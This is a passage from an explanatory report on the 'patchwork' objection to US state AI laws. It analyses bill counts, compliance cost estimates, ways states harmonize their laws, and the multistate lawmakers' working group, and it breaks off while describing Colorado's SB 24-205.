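# The patchwork objection to state AI laws and efforts to make those laws match

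## What the patchwork objection claims

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on artificial intelligence (AI). State legislatures have written most AI-specific rules, and those rules differ in whom they cover, what they require and who enforces them. Technology companies and business groups call the result a patchwork. Their argument, the patchwork objection, is that complying with all the differing state rules costs so much that states should not make them, or that Congress should replace them. Some state lawmakers, governors and AI companies have responded with harmonization, which means making several states' laws alike in definitions, duties and enforcement without a federal law that requires it.

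### Why states legislate while Congress does not

Congress has passed narrow AI laws, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires online platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours. Broader bills have stalled. Leading members of both parties harshly criticized a bipartisan House draft in June 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Part of the dispute is over preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Congress declined to enact preemption for AI in 2025.

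State legislatures already govern many of the fields in which people use AI. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a history of how Congress handled earlier technologies, give mortgage lending and self-driving cars as examples. They add that a state may legislate as a tactic, either to force Congress to act or to have a rule in place before bargaining over the federal one begins. Public opinion also encourages states to legislate. Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites polls in which approval of the internet industry peaked in 2015 and then fell.

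State laws also serve as a hedge, providing protection if federal AI safety policy is missing, weak or reversed. Reversal is a concern because much federal AI policy consists of executive orders, which a new president can revoke. IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan* recounts how President Trump's second administration quickly rolled back President Biden's order on AI. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, an essay on the New York State Senate's website, therefore calls the choice between a patchwork and a coherent federal law a false one, arguing that the real alternative to state laws is almost no lasting federal law.

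A state statute survives a change of president, but Congress can preempt it, a court can strike it down, and the state's own legislature can repeal it. In May 2026, Colorado's legislature repealed and replaced its 2024 law on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending before that law had taken effect.

### The objection and the reply to it

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology firms, restated the objection on December 1, 2026. Its announcement, Jones (2026), *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, identifies varying definitions, obligations and enforcement standards as the problem. In it, Megan Stokes, the group's state policy director, said that "broad and inconsistent state laws risk creating unnecessary compliance burdens" and called for a consistent national approach.

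The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby with members in every industry, focuses more on how the strictest state's laws affect companies elsewhere. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the Chamber, said that companies operating nationwide are "effectively bound by the most restrictive state laws", wherever they are based.

OpenAI made its version of the objection in March 2025, in proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan. After citing 781 state bills, OpenAI (2025) wrote that "this patchwork of regulations risks bogging down innovation". It asked the government to shield companies from state rules on the security of the most advanced models if they joined a voluntary federal partnership, and conceded in a footnote that preemption would take an act of Congress. Meyer (2025) observed in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* that the partnership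 would have set no rules of its own. A company that wants to replace fifty rules with a voluntary arrangement is asking for something different from one that wants a single rule, even when both use the word patchwork.

Defenders of state laws answer that variety is useful. StateScoop's opinion article *Congress must preserve state authority in AI governance* cites Justice Louis Brandeis, who in 1932 compared the states to laboratories in which one state tries a policy and the others learn from the result. Weinberg, in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, adds that independent legislatures working in parallel address problems that a single regulator never would. This argument is persuasive for a young technology because nobody yet knows the right rules. But Brandeis required that the experiment pose no risk to the rest of the country, and the Chamber's complaint is that a large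 state's experiment affects other states. The argument also depends on the states trying different things, so it is a weaker defense of laws that legislators have deliberately made alike.

### Five claims inside one objection

People who use the word patchwork usually run several claims together, and each needs its own evidence.

The simplest claim is that there are too many laws. Supporting it requires a count of the enacted laws that bind the same company at the same time. Advocates most often quote the number of bills introduced, but most bills die, and many that pass only fund research or govern state agencies. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) sorted 276 AI-related laws enacted from 2023 through 2025 and found that only 33 contained rules specific to companies that develop or deploy AI.

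A second claim is that definitions and deadlines differ. Testing it requires comparing the statutes provision by provision and recording the extra work each difference causes. California's law on advanced models, for example, covers those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* points out that a Michigan bill instead covered any entity that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, regardless of computing power. A company could meet only one of these definitions, but its lawyers would have to check both.

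A more serious charge is that the laws contradict each other, so that a company breaks one by obeying another. Bradley, also of the Chamber, wrote of "a maze of contradictory requirements". The International Center for Law & Economics' *State Approaches to AI Regulation Are a Patchwork*, a think-tank brief, also refers to contradictory operational demands. Proving the charge would require two provisions that a company could not obey at the same time, and the brief contains no such pair. Fu and Phillips-Robins concluded in September 2025 that the feared chaos of conflicting rules had not materialized, though states have passed many laws since then.

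Another version of the objection is that a patchwork burdens small firms more heavily because some compliance costs are fixed, meaning they do not shrink with the size of the business. A company of ten people takes about as long to read a dozen statutes as a company of ten thousand, and has less revenue to pay for it. The economic reasoning is sound, but measuring the size of the effect would require data on compliance spending as a share of revenue for firms of different sizes, after accounting for the exemptions that many laws give to small firms. Advocates mostly offer surveys in which owners say they are worried. The App Association, a trade group for small software companies, told S&P Global that the risk to small firms is high but granted that "the full economic impact remains uncertain".

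The last claim is that one large state ends up setting the rules for the rest. Supporting it would require evidence that companies apply that state's rule to customers everywhere because running two versions of a product costs more. Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that even then, Congress has good reason to step in only if the rule is also bad. Their example is Vermont, which in 2014 required labels on genetically modified food. No other state had such a law in force, but about half had bills or ballot measures pending, and most experts thought the food posed no additional risk. Less than a month after Vermont's law took effect, President Obama signed a weaker federal standard that replaced it.

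This last claim is hard to reconcile with the others. If a company follows the strictest state's rule everywhere, it runs one compliance program, and its complaint is that the rule is strict. If it adjusts to each state in turn, it bears the costs of complying with different rules, but no single state sets the rule for the country. An advocate can fairly make both complaints about different laws, but for the same provision, one complaint tends to rule out the other.

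Business groups complain that state AI laws reach beyond state borders, but that reach also gives the laws much of their value as a hedge. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that the California, New York and Illinois laws, as written, cover any major developer whose models people in those states can use. When such a developer publishes its safety plans for California, Texas residents can read them too.

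### Duplication, divergence and conflict

Two state laws on the same subject can relate in three ways, and the cost to a company is very different in each.

Duplication means that both states require the same thing. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both apply their heavier duties to large frontier developers, meaning companies that train models above the 10^26 threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million. Both laws require these companies to publish a safety framework that states how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* shows that the definitions are largely identical. One well-drafted framework can therefore meet most of both states' requirements, and the extra cost is mainly a second round of legal review.

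Divergence means that the states have different requirements, but a company can meet both. California gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. New York gives 72 hours from when the developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. A company that reports to both states on New York's schedule complies with both laws, but has less time to investigate before it files.

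A true conflict has no such solution. Suppose one state ordered a company to keep every chatbot conversation for two years and another ordered it to delete the same conversations after thirty days. The company might still be able to comply with both laws by applying each one only to residents of the state that passed it. Conflicts over the design of the model itself are the hardest to avoid, because companies usually offer the same model in every state.

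The closest thing to a documented example of a conflict is an allegation in President Trump's executive order of December 2025. According to the law firm Benesch, the order suggests that state laws requiring a company to alter its model's outputs may clash with federal law against deceptive business practices. That conflict would be between a state and the federal government. If a court agreed that it existed, federal law would prevail, so the company would know which rule to follow.

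### Laws on developers and laws on businesses that use AI

The cost depends on whom a law covers. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks legislation, separates laws on companies that build AI models, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from laws on "deployers", businesses that use AI tools to deal with customers.

Frontier laws belong to the first group and reach very few companies. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, though analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The laws could reach more companies unless legislators raise the threshold. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

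Laws on the use of AI apply to many thousands of businesses, including lenders, landlords, clinics and online tutors. The duties often differ in kind, so meeting the strictest one does not satisfy the rest. The law firm Jones Walker gives the example of a company that uses generative AI for credit scoring. The company has to ask whether Utah treats the service as a regulated occupation, which would require it to disclose its use of AI. If its AI also affects hiring in Illinois, it must notify applicants and make sure that the results do not unfairly disadvantage one group. New York City requires annual bias audits of hiring tools, and federal fair-lending law also applies. These rules do not contradict each other, but each one that applies adds to the company's compliance work.

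Chatbot rules show the same pattern. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), an overview by the startup advocacy group Engine, describes a Washington law that requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as non-human, a Maine ban on therapy chatbots and an Oregon law that lets individuals sue. Engine says the main problem for startups is that the rules are inconsistent, which is plausible for a small company with a chat feature in a dozen states.

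The claim about small firms is much weaker against frontier laws, whose heavier duties begin at $500 million in revenue. Engine disagrees, arguing that a standard designed for the largest developers still affects startups that build products on their models. But Engine is criticizing a template that California, New York and Illinois already share. Making more state laws match would not address its concern, which is about what the rule requires.

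Fu and Phillips-Robins find that the case for a single national rule is strongest for model development, because the market is national and everyone gets the same product. They find the case weaker for most uses of AI, where local rules can suit local conditions. Yet model development is also where the states have moved closest to a common text on their own.

### Ways to reduce divergence

Of the four main methods, only the first needs Congress.

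- Federal preemption replaces state rules with a national one. A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a federal ceiling forbids them to go further. Intermediate designs exist: Hung (2026) discusses conditional preemption, waivers and federal incentives for states to adopt model laws. Vehicle emissions provide a precedent. In 1967 Congress overrode state rules but let California seek a waiver, and carmakers learned to live with two standards.
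- Copied statutes spread when one legislature borrows the enacted text of another. Lawmakers do this often, as CCIA's *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes. Illinois became the third state to use the California template in 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but it added a requirement for independent audits. Each borrower can make such additions, so copying narrows the differences without closing them.
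- Model bills are texts written for introduction, with small changes, in many states. The oldest machinery for this is the Uniform Law Commission, a body of more than 300 unpaid lawyers whom the states appoint. They study where state laws ought to match and draft statutes to that end, as Virginia's uniform law commission explains. Legislatures remain free to ignore the drafts.
- Recognition means that a state accepts compliance with another set of rules as compliance with its own. Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal rule on incident reporting that is at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer then declares that it will follow the federal rule, and California treats it as compliant for as long as it does; if it fails, it has violated California law as well. Illinois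 extends the idea to risk mitigation and audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. California's clause covers federal rules only, so a report filed in New York does not discharge the duty to report in California.

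## Estimates of what divergent state laws cost

State AI laws impose two kinds of cost on the companies that obey them. The cost of regulation is what a company spends to do what the laws require, such as testing a hiring tool for bias or writing a safety framework, and it would spend this even if every state had the same law. The cost of divergence is the extra it spends because the laws differ, for example when its lawyers compare a dozen definitions of a chatbot. The patchwork objection depends on the cost of divergence, since a national law with the same requirements would remove only that cost. Most of the figures in the debate mix the two costs or measure only the cost of regulation.

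### From bills introduced to laws that bind companies

Crenshaw and Richards cite more than 1,100 AI bills introduced in 2025. The total reached 1,208 by the end of the year, according to MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*. States enacted 144 of them, and 28 of those (about one in 43 of all the bills introduced) placed duties on private companies that develop or deploy AI.

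Most of the other laws had little to do with how companies build or use AI. Sixty-seven of the year's laws restricted deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, audio or video of real people), and most of those laws apply to the person who makes or spreads the fake. Another 22 covered only government agencies' use of AI, and 27 imposed no duties on anyone, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*.

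Even 28 is more laws than any single company faces. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), written in November when there were 26, describes each one. Fifteen of them each applied to deployers in one narrow field, such as food delivery, public utilities or software that helps landlords set rents. One required New Mexico's board of nursing to write standards. Another postponed the expiry of a 2024 Utah law. Only four placed broad duties on developers, three of them in California and one in Texas. New York added a fifth, the RAISE Act, by the end of the year.

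Other trackers get different totals because they define an AI bill differently. MultiState includes bills on self-driving cars, facial recognition and school funding. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a report for the Future of Privacy Forum, counted only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI, and found 210 in 42 states. It left out bills that mention AI in passing, changes to criminal law, and bills on subjects such as elections, housing and agriculture. Even so, about a quarter of the 210 set no duties for industry. When the report came out in October 2025, governors had signed 11 and were considering nine more. The exclusions leave out some real obligations, such as those that housing laws on rent-setting software place on software companies.

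Counts of the laws enacted in 2025 vary just as widely. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* counted 22 by late June, while the Consumer Federation of America (2025) counted 219 by September. Counts of the laws that bind private companies differ much less. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) lists 27 laws in 14 states from 2023 through 2025 that directly or indirectly affect private developers and deployers. Hayden's count for the same three years is 33 laws in 12 states.

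Critics and defenders of state AI regulation have reached similar conclusions about the 2025 bills. Dean Ball, a critic of many state AI laws, had worked in the Trump administration's science office. In his Hyperdimensional newsletter essay *What's up with the States?*, he judged that the vast majority of the 1,000 bills were no cause for concern and that several dozen were substantively regulatory. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, sorted the bills separately in *Mythbusting the supposed "1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation"*. He found that roughly 40% were not really about AI and that about 90% of the rest set no specific requirements for AI developers. He estimated that at most about 40 proposed bills a year matter for frontier model development, and that most of those fail.

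Ball withdrew part of this reassurance in January 2026, writing in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* that substantive bills had become too numerous for one person to cover. The bills dealt with liability, pricing algorithms, companion chatbots, child safety and occupational licensing, and states were taking several different approaches to each topic. Such differences between rules on the same subject support the objection more strongly than any total does.

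The bill totals for 2026 are also less reliable than they look. The Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) gives more than 800, a figure it took from the National Conference of State Legislatures on March 20. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, had cited 1,200 by April, according to Hayden. Engine and Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) both give more than 1,500. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* explains that 23 states let unfinished bills carry over from 2025, so some bills may be counted in both years. New York legislators often introduce the same measure in both chambers, and MultiState counts each copy.

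States considered more AI bills in 2026 but enacted fewer laws. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) counted 109 AI laws enacted by July 1, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states that had enacted any fell from 39 to 29. Laws on companion chatbots became more common, however. Two states passed them in 2025, and 14 passed such laws or similar ones in the first half of 2026. Most of the new laws build on earlier ones from California and New York, though Republican-backed bills more often include strong age checks and parental controls. A company with a chatbot could therefore face more rules in 2026 even though states passed fewer AI laws overall.

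By the end of 2025, 14 states had passed the laws on the Future of Privacy Forum's list. Some law firms tell clients to expect more variety than the statutes contain. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2026) advises companies to account for 50 different regulatory frameworks, which is cautious planning advice but a poor description of current law.

### The Chamber of Commerce's national estimate

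The number of laws doesn't show their cost, since one demanding law may cost more than twenty that each require a short notice. The US Chamber of Commerce has tried to estimate the cost in dollars, starting from a Common Sense Institute study of Colorado's 2024 law on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. The institute, a research group, projected that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in economic output by 2030 because of the law.

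Crenshaw and Richards describe how the Chamber extended this result to the country. It borrowed the institute's method, assumed that Colorado's requirements applied in every state, and used a model of the national economy from REMI, a company that supplies such models. The Chamber reports two effects:

- The requirements slow small businesses' investment in AI by 0.17%, which could cost 92,000 jobs.
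- Productivity falls by 1%, the decline that the institute projected for Colorado, which could cost up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in gross domestic product by 2030.

The Chamber's calculation applies the same strict law in every state, so it includes no cost from divergence. The model would give the same losses if Congress passed Colorado's text as a federal statute and overrode every state law on the subject. The result is an argument against that law at any level of government, but it doesn't measure what companies would save if states made their differing laws match.

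The Chamber might reply that national companies already follow the most restrictive state's law everywhere. That is plausible for a model that a developer trains once and sells in every state, but less so for the decisions that Colorado's law covered. A lender can give Colorado applicants an extra notice or a right of appeal without offering the same to applicants in Ohio, and an employer that hires nobody in Colorado has no reason to follow the law.

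The larger figure also depends heavily on the assumed 1% loss of productivity. The model estimates the jobs and output that such a loss would eliminate, but does not test whether the law would cause the loss. A 0.1% loss would presumably produce a result about a tenth as large. Crenshaw and Richards also leave out any benefit from the law, such as fewer wrongful refusals of credit, so their figures are gross costs.

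The Chamber's estimate of the national loss of output is also puzzlingly small compared with its estimate for Colorado. Colorado accounts for about 2% of the US economy, so simple scaling would make the national loss about 50 times as large, but the Chamber's figure is less than eight times as large. Crenshaw and Richards do not explain the gap. One possible reason is that some of Colorado's projected loss consists of business moving to other states, which would be a gain for those states and could not happen if every state had the same law.

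The scenario has become less relevant. Ball reported that versions of Colorado's law had reached nearly 20 legislatures by early 2025 and then failed almost everywhere. Engine describes Colorado's replacement for the law as based on notice and disclosure instead of risk management programs and impact assessments.

### Evidence on small firms

The Chamber also surveyed small businesses and reports that 65% are concerned about rising litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws. A third of owners said they would scale down their use of AI if faced with rules like those in Colorado and California, and another fifth said they would be less likely to use it at all. These last two answers are about how demanding particular laws are, not how much laws differ, and the owners might answer the same way about an identical federal rule. All of the answers are predictions,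 and owners who expect a rule to be expensive sometimes find that it does not apply to them.

Crenshaw and Richards add that new California rules on automated decisions, privacy and cybersecurity will cost small businesses in the state nearly $16,000 a year. They extend the concern to 29.2 million small businesses elsewhere and give the example of a local coffee shop owner who wants to use AI to expand across state lines. The $16,000 estimate covers only one state's rules, and much of it is unrelated to AI. California's privacy law, which the rules implement, applies mainly to companies that have annual revenue above about $26 million or trade heavily in personal data, so it doesn't cover an ordinary coffee shop.

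The App Association (2025) writes that compliance costs make up 17.22% of the total cost of building an AI system subject to regulation, and credits an EU-funded study. The number goes back to a 2021 study by the Centre for European Policy Studies and two consultancies for the European Commission, which was then preparing the EU's AI Act. The researchers took an AI system that cost €170,000 to develop and estimated that meeting all the proposed requirements for high-risk systems would cost about €29,000. They later explained that the figure applies to a company that does none of the required work already. A company that already keeps records and tests its products would pay less.

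The estimate's European origin matters more than the exact percentage because the AI Act is a single regulation for 27 countries, meant partly to prevent the kind of patchwork the App Association fears. The 17.22% is therefore an estimate of what a strict law costs after governments have agreed on a common text. The association's other European examples have the same problem. Apple and Meta delayed AI products in Europe because of concerns about rules that apply across the whole European Union.

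The App Association's example of penalties also doesn't measure the cost of compliance. It notes that Colorado's 2024 law allowed fines of up to $20,000 per violation and warns of mountains of fees if every state passed something similar. But a company pays a fine only when it breaks a law. The threat of 51 separate fines may well make a small firm spend more on lawyers, but the association does not estimate that spending, which is the relevant cost.

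In S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Little tech braces for impact of state AI law patchwork* (2025), Kara Lowe, who runs a technology business group in Kansas City, said that chief executives find it hard to innovate when they do not know which rules are coming. Lowe contrasted Garmin, a large maker of fitness devices that has a compliance team, with smaller companies that cannot afford one. Colorado's 2024 law, according to the same article, exempted businesses with fewer than 50 employees from its risk assessment requirements. Such an exemption removes much of the cost of regulation for a small firm but only part of the cost of divergence, because the firm still has to read each law to find out whether it is exempt.

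### The older estimate for privacy laws

The argument about AI follows one that technology groups made about privacy. In *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (2022), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, estimated that if all 50 states passed their own privacy laws, businesses would spend $98 billion to $112 billion a year complying with the laws of states other than their own. Over ten years the total would exceed $1 trillion, including at least $200 billion for small businesses.

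The foundation's figure is more relevant to the patchwork objection than the Chamber's estimate, because it is meant to include costs that cross state lines. But those costs don't always result from differences between state laws. For example, an Ohio retailer that has to delete a Californian customer's data on request needs a system for finding and deleting it. The foundation's figure includes this as an out-of-state cost, although the retailer would need the same system if Ohio's law matched California's word for word.

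Adding up the costs of 50 laws also overstates the total to the extent that companies can reuse their work. A retailer that has built a deletion system for California can use it for customers in Virginia, and has to pay only for whatever Virginia does differently. Reuse has been common in privacy law. About 20 states had passed comprehensive privacy laws by 2025, and most borrowed heavily from Virginia's text. The cost of an additional state AI law likewise depends on how much of its earlier work a company can reuse.

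### SB 53 and the search for a contradiction

None of these estimates covers the frontier laws. California's SB 53 would be the natural one to study, since its heavier duties apply to only a few large companies. Besides the safety framework and incident reports, these companies must submit to the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. While the bill was still before the legislature, Ball observed that developers would choose their own safety procedures and wouldn't need a government official's approval.

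The added cost of SB 53 is the cost of what a developer must now write down, disclose and report beyond what it already did. A company that already tested its models and published its safety policies would have done much of that testing anyway, so counting its whole safety budget as a compliance cost would exaggerate the law's effect. Ball did expect some extra work, warning that the bill's definition of a critical safety incident was somewhat too broad and could lead developers to file a great many reports. Reports that only California requires are a cost of regulation, and divergence adds to that cost when New York requires the same incident to be reported by a different deadline. Separating the two costs would require developers to disclose how many staff hours they spend on each law after the first.

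Advocates have also had time to find a case in which obeying one state's AI law means breaking another's. In 2025, Adler asked critics to point to actual contradictions instead of implying them with the number of bills. By December 2026, a year later, states had passed more than a hundred more laws. Jones's CCIA announcement that month warns that inconsistencies can raise compliance costs, but it gives no amount and names no two laws that a company cannot obey together.

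The harshest examples critics give each concern a single law. Engine describes a Tennessee bill, SB 1493, as making it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to simulate human conversation or provide emotional support. On that description, the law could affect a developer's whole business, because a developer trains a model once and cannot easily train another for Tennessee. But no other state requires companies to build such a chatbot, so a developer that obeyed Tennessee would lose a product without breaking another state's law. Ball made a similar complaint about Illinois, which bars AI from offering therapy without a licensed professional, and asked how a general chatbot could comply when a lonely user wants help with a low mood. If that criticism is right, the law would be just as unworkable with all 50 states adopting it.

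### An example with invented numbers

A simple sum separates the two costs. A company first pays to meet the strictest law that applies to it. It then pays for whatever each remaining state does differently:

total cost = cost of the strictest law + (number of other states × cost of each state's differences)

Every figure in the table is invented. The frontier lab faces safety laws in three states. The ten-person firm sells an app with a chatbot and faces chatbot laws in twelve states.

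| Invented annual figures | Frontier lab | Ten-person firm |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1 billion | $2 million |
| Meeting the strictest law once | $5,000,000 | $30,000 |
| Differences, per remaining state | $250,000 | $4,000 |
| Number of remaining states | 2 | 11 |
| Cost of divergence | $500,000 | $44,000 |
| Total cost | $5,500,000 | $74,000 |
| Divergence as a share of total cost | 9% | 59% |
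| Total cost as a share of revenue | 0.55% | 3.7% |

The lab spends far more on compliance than the small firm, but little of that spending comes from differences between state laws. Those differences account for most of the small firm's compliance budget because, although each law requires less of the firm, it must still pay the fixed cost of reading each additional statute.

If the states adopt matching texts, and a lawyer still has to check each one at a tenth of the earlier cost, the small firm's total falls by more than half, from $74,000 to $34,400. The lab's falls from $5.5 million to $5.05 million. A federal law that kept the same duties and displaced the state laws would lower the totals slightly further, to $30,000 and $5 million. A federal law that displaced the state laws without replacing them would save the lab the full $5.5 million, eleven times its cost of divergence. On these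 numbers, a large developer that complains about a patchwork has much more to gain from weaker duties than from matching ones.

The estimate for the small firm depends most on the assumed cost of $4,000 per state. That figure might be reasonable if states differ only in the wording of a notice. If each of the eleven remaining states required its own system for checking users' ages, the figure could be $20,000, and the cost of divergence would rise to $220,000, or 11% of revenue. The firm would then look for a cheaper option. It could use the strictest age check everywhere and lose some customers in states that do not require one, or stop selling in a few small states. Those losses are also costs of divergence, though they would not appear in a legal budget. Because the firm can choose the cheapest option, the cost of running twelve separate systems is an upper limit on what the differences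 cost it.

The result for the lab depends on how many states pass frontier laws and how similar those laws are. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* found that a Massachusetts bill copied California's text, but that most of the other frontier bills under consideration added their own provisions, such as the duties to protect children in the Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah bills. If twenty states enacted such laws, and complying with each of the nineteen besides the strictest still cost $250,000 a year, divergence would cost the lab $4.75 million a year, almost as much as meeting the strictest law.

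## The multistate lawmakers' group and the laws on high-risk AI

When much of a firm's compliance costs come from differences between state laws, the cheapest remedy is for legislators to agree on a text before any state enacts it. A group of state legislators began trying to do this in 2023, mainly for laws on high-risk AI, which companies use in decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. Colorado and Virginia legislators passed bills based on the group's shared approach. Colorado's governor signed the bill with reservations, and Virginia's governor vetoed his state's version. Colorado replaced its law with a much lighter one in May 2026.

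### How the working group operated

The Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group grew out of earlier work on privacy. Democratic state senators James Maroney of Connecticut and Robert Rodriguez of Colorado began talking while they were working on their states' data privacy laws. IAPP's *What's next for US state-level AI legislation* (2023) reports how Maroney explained the idea to a conference of AI and privacy professionals. He said legislators get stuck in a "state silo" and don't necessarily know what other states are working on. He wanted them to share expertise on technology, which many of them lack, and advice on getting bills passed. He hoped that aligned definitions would make the laws a little easier for his audience to comply with.

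More than 60 lawmakers from over half the states began meeting in September 2023, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. By October 2024 the group had more than 200 members from at least 45 states. The group was a direct response to the patchwork objection. Maroney told the outlet that lawmakers had heard "loud and clear" from the technology industry that it disliked a patchwork. He argued that states that collaborated early could agree on common concepts and definitions and still tailor their own bills.

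The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a Washington think tank funded by corporations and foundations, handled the group's administration. When FPF (2024) announced the enlarged group, it named a steering committee of eleven, three of them Republicans. Maroney was the chair and Rodriguez was a member. The others were legislators from Alaska, Florida, Maryland, Minnesota, New York, Texas and Virginia and an official of California's privacy agency.

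The committee chose the topics and speakers. *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*, from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), explains that sessions with outside experts alternated with closed ones for lawmakers and their staff. All sessions ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The rule made candid discussion easier, but it also kept outsiders from seeing who had shaped a draft. FPF would not name the members outside the steering committee either, which later exposed the group to criticism.

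Members had no obligations. They could write model bills on their own initiative, but a member's draft did not carry the endorsement of the other members, the steering committee or FPF. In December 2024, 62 legislators from 32 states signed an open letter, which IAPP published. They agreed on broad goals: strong privacy laws as the basis for AI policy, a right for consumers to know when AI makes a consequential decision about them, and human oversight of important systems. They promised draft model bills by the start of January 2025 and conceded that legislation might differ across states. The Consumer Federation of America reported a hearing that month on three pieces of legislation.

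The group could give a legislator in Virginia a drafted bill, definitions that another legislature had already debated, and colleagues to call when lobbyists made a claim about another state. But it couldn't stop a committee from amending the text, and it had no influence over a veto.

### The Future of Privacy Forum withdraws

FPF stopped coordinating the group on February 25, 2025. Jules Polonetsky, its chief executive, wrote that critics of state AI legislation had been making inaccurate claims on social media and elsewhere. He denied that FPF was partisan or that it worked to import European-style regulation into American states. He wrote that more than 90% of FPF's funding came from the private sector and that the government grants mentioned in a recent opinion article did not pay for the working group. He defended the group as a way to avoid "a potential patchwork of conflicting and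 discordant AI laws", but said FPF would withdraw because it did not want misperceptions about the group to damage its wider mission.

In an April 7 letter, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, alleged that FPF had taken federal grants under President Biden to promote "equitable" AI and had then rewritten its website to hide the connection (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). He also listed the Colorado, Virginia and Texas bills on high-risk AI as products of FPF's assistance, and asked for records of its meetings, staff and communications.

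The evidence for these charges is uneven. Cruz supports the claim about the website by quoting two titles for the same FPF press release, an earlier one that mentions Biden's executive order on AI and a later one that doesn't. He raises the possibility that grant money paid for the working group but gives no evidence that it did. Polonetsky had already said that FPF played no part in the Texas bill. Its sponsor, Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican member of the steering committee, had worked on it with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank.

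Cruz, who favored a federal moratorium on state AI rules, treated the coordination as part of the problem, though people who object to a patchwork of state laws might be expected to welcome a body that helped states act together. He presumably objected because coordination could spread rules he opposed to more states.

The group continued for at least a few months after losing its host. In May 2025 its members were preparing an open letter against a House proposal to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium*. Katie Fry Hester, a Maryland state senator on the steering committee, was asking the Republicans who had signed the December letter to join.

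Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy then took over as neutral host, but for a new group. Kshirsagar (2025), in *The State AI Policy Forum*, announced that the forum would first meet on September 26, 2025. Much like the old group, it is invitation-only, uses the Chatham House Rule and has a steering committee of legislators. It adds an advisory council of academics, and its stated focus is "knowledge building rather than outcomes". Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* described it as a fresh start for legislators. The forum can help legislators understand the same evidence, but it is further from producing a common bill than the working group was.

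The working group has had little public presence in 2026, and other bodies have taken up parts of its work. The National Conference of State Legislatures, to which all the state legislatures belong, included an AI policy in the business of its July summit, according to its *Policy Directives and Resolutions* (2026). Maroney has been co-chairing a group within Connecticut's legislature that first met around the start of September.

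### Colorado enacts the shared text alone

Maroney's first attempt at AI regulation, in 2023, began with ambitious rules and ended as a law mostly about how Connecticut's own agencies use AI. His second, SB 2, came out in February 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut Lawmaker Gains Prominence as States Grapple With AI* (2024) reported that the working group had helped him write it, with the aim of avoiding a patchwork of state laws.

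Rodriguez introduced a matching bill in Colorado. He and Maroney wanted identical texts that other states or Congress could use as a framework, according to *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024), an article in The Sum & Substance, a news site run by the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. As Colorado's bill approached its final votes, Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, announced that he would veto SB 2. Rodriguez could either drop his bill or make Colorado the only state with such a law. The administration of Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, wanted him to settle for a task force. Rodriguez went ahead with the bill, SB 24-205, which passed the Senate 28–7 and the House 41–22.

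The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered any AI system that made a consequential decision about a Colorado resident or was a substantial factor in one. These were decisions about education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. An AI output counted as a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome. A bank therefore could not avoid the law merely by having a loan officer look at an AI system's score before refusing a loan.

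The law centered on algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people on the basis of race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. Covering impact as well as treatment made the law demanding. A hiring tool that rejects far more women than men can have a discriminatory impact without anyone intending it, and a company can detect this only by examining the results for many applicants together.

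The law required both developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of such discrimination. It also gave each specific duties.

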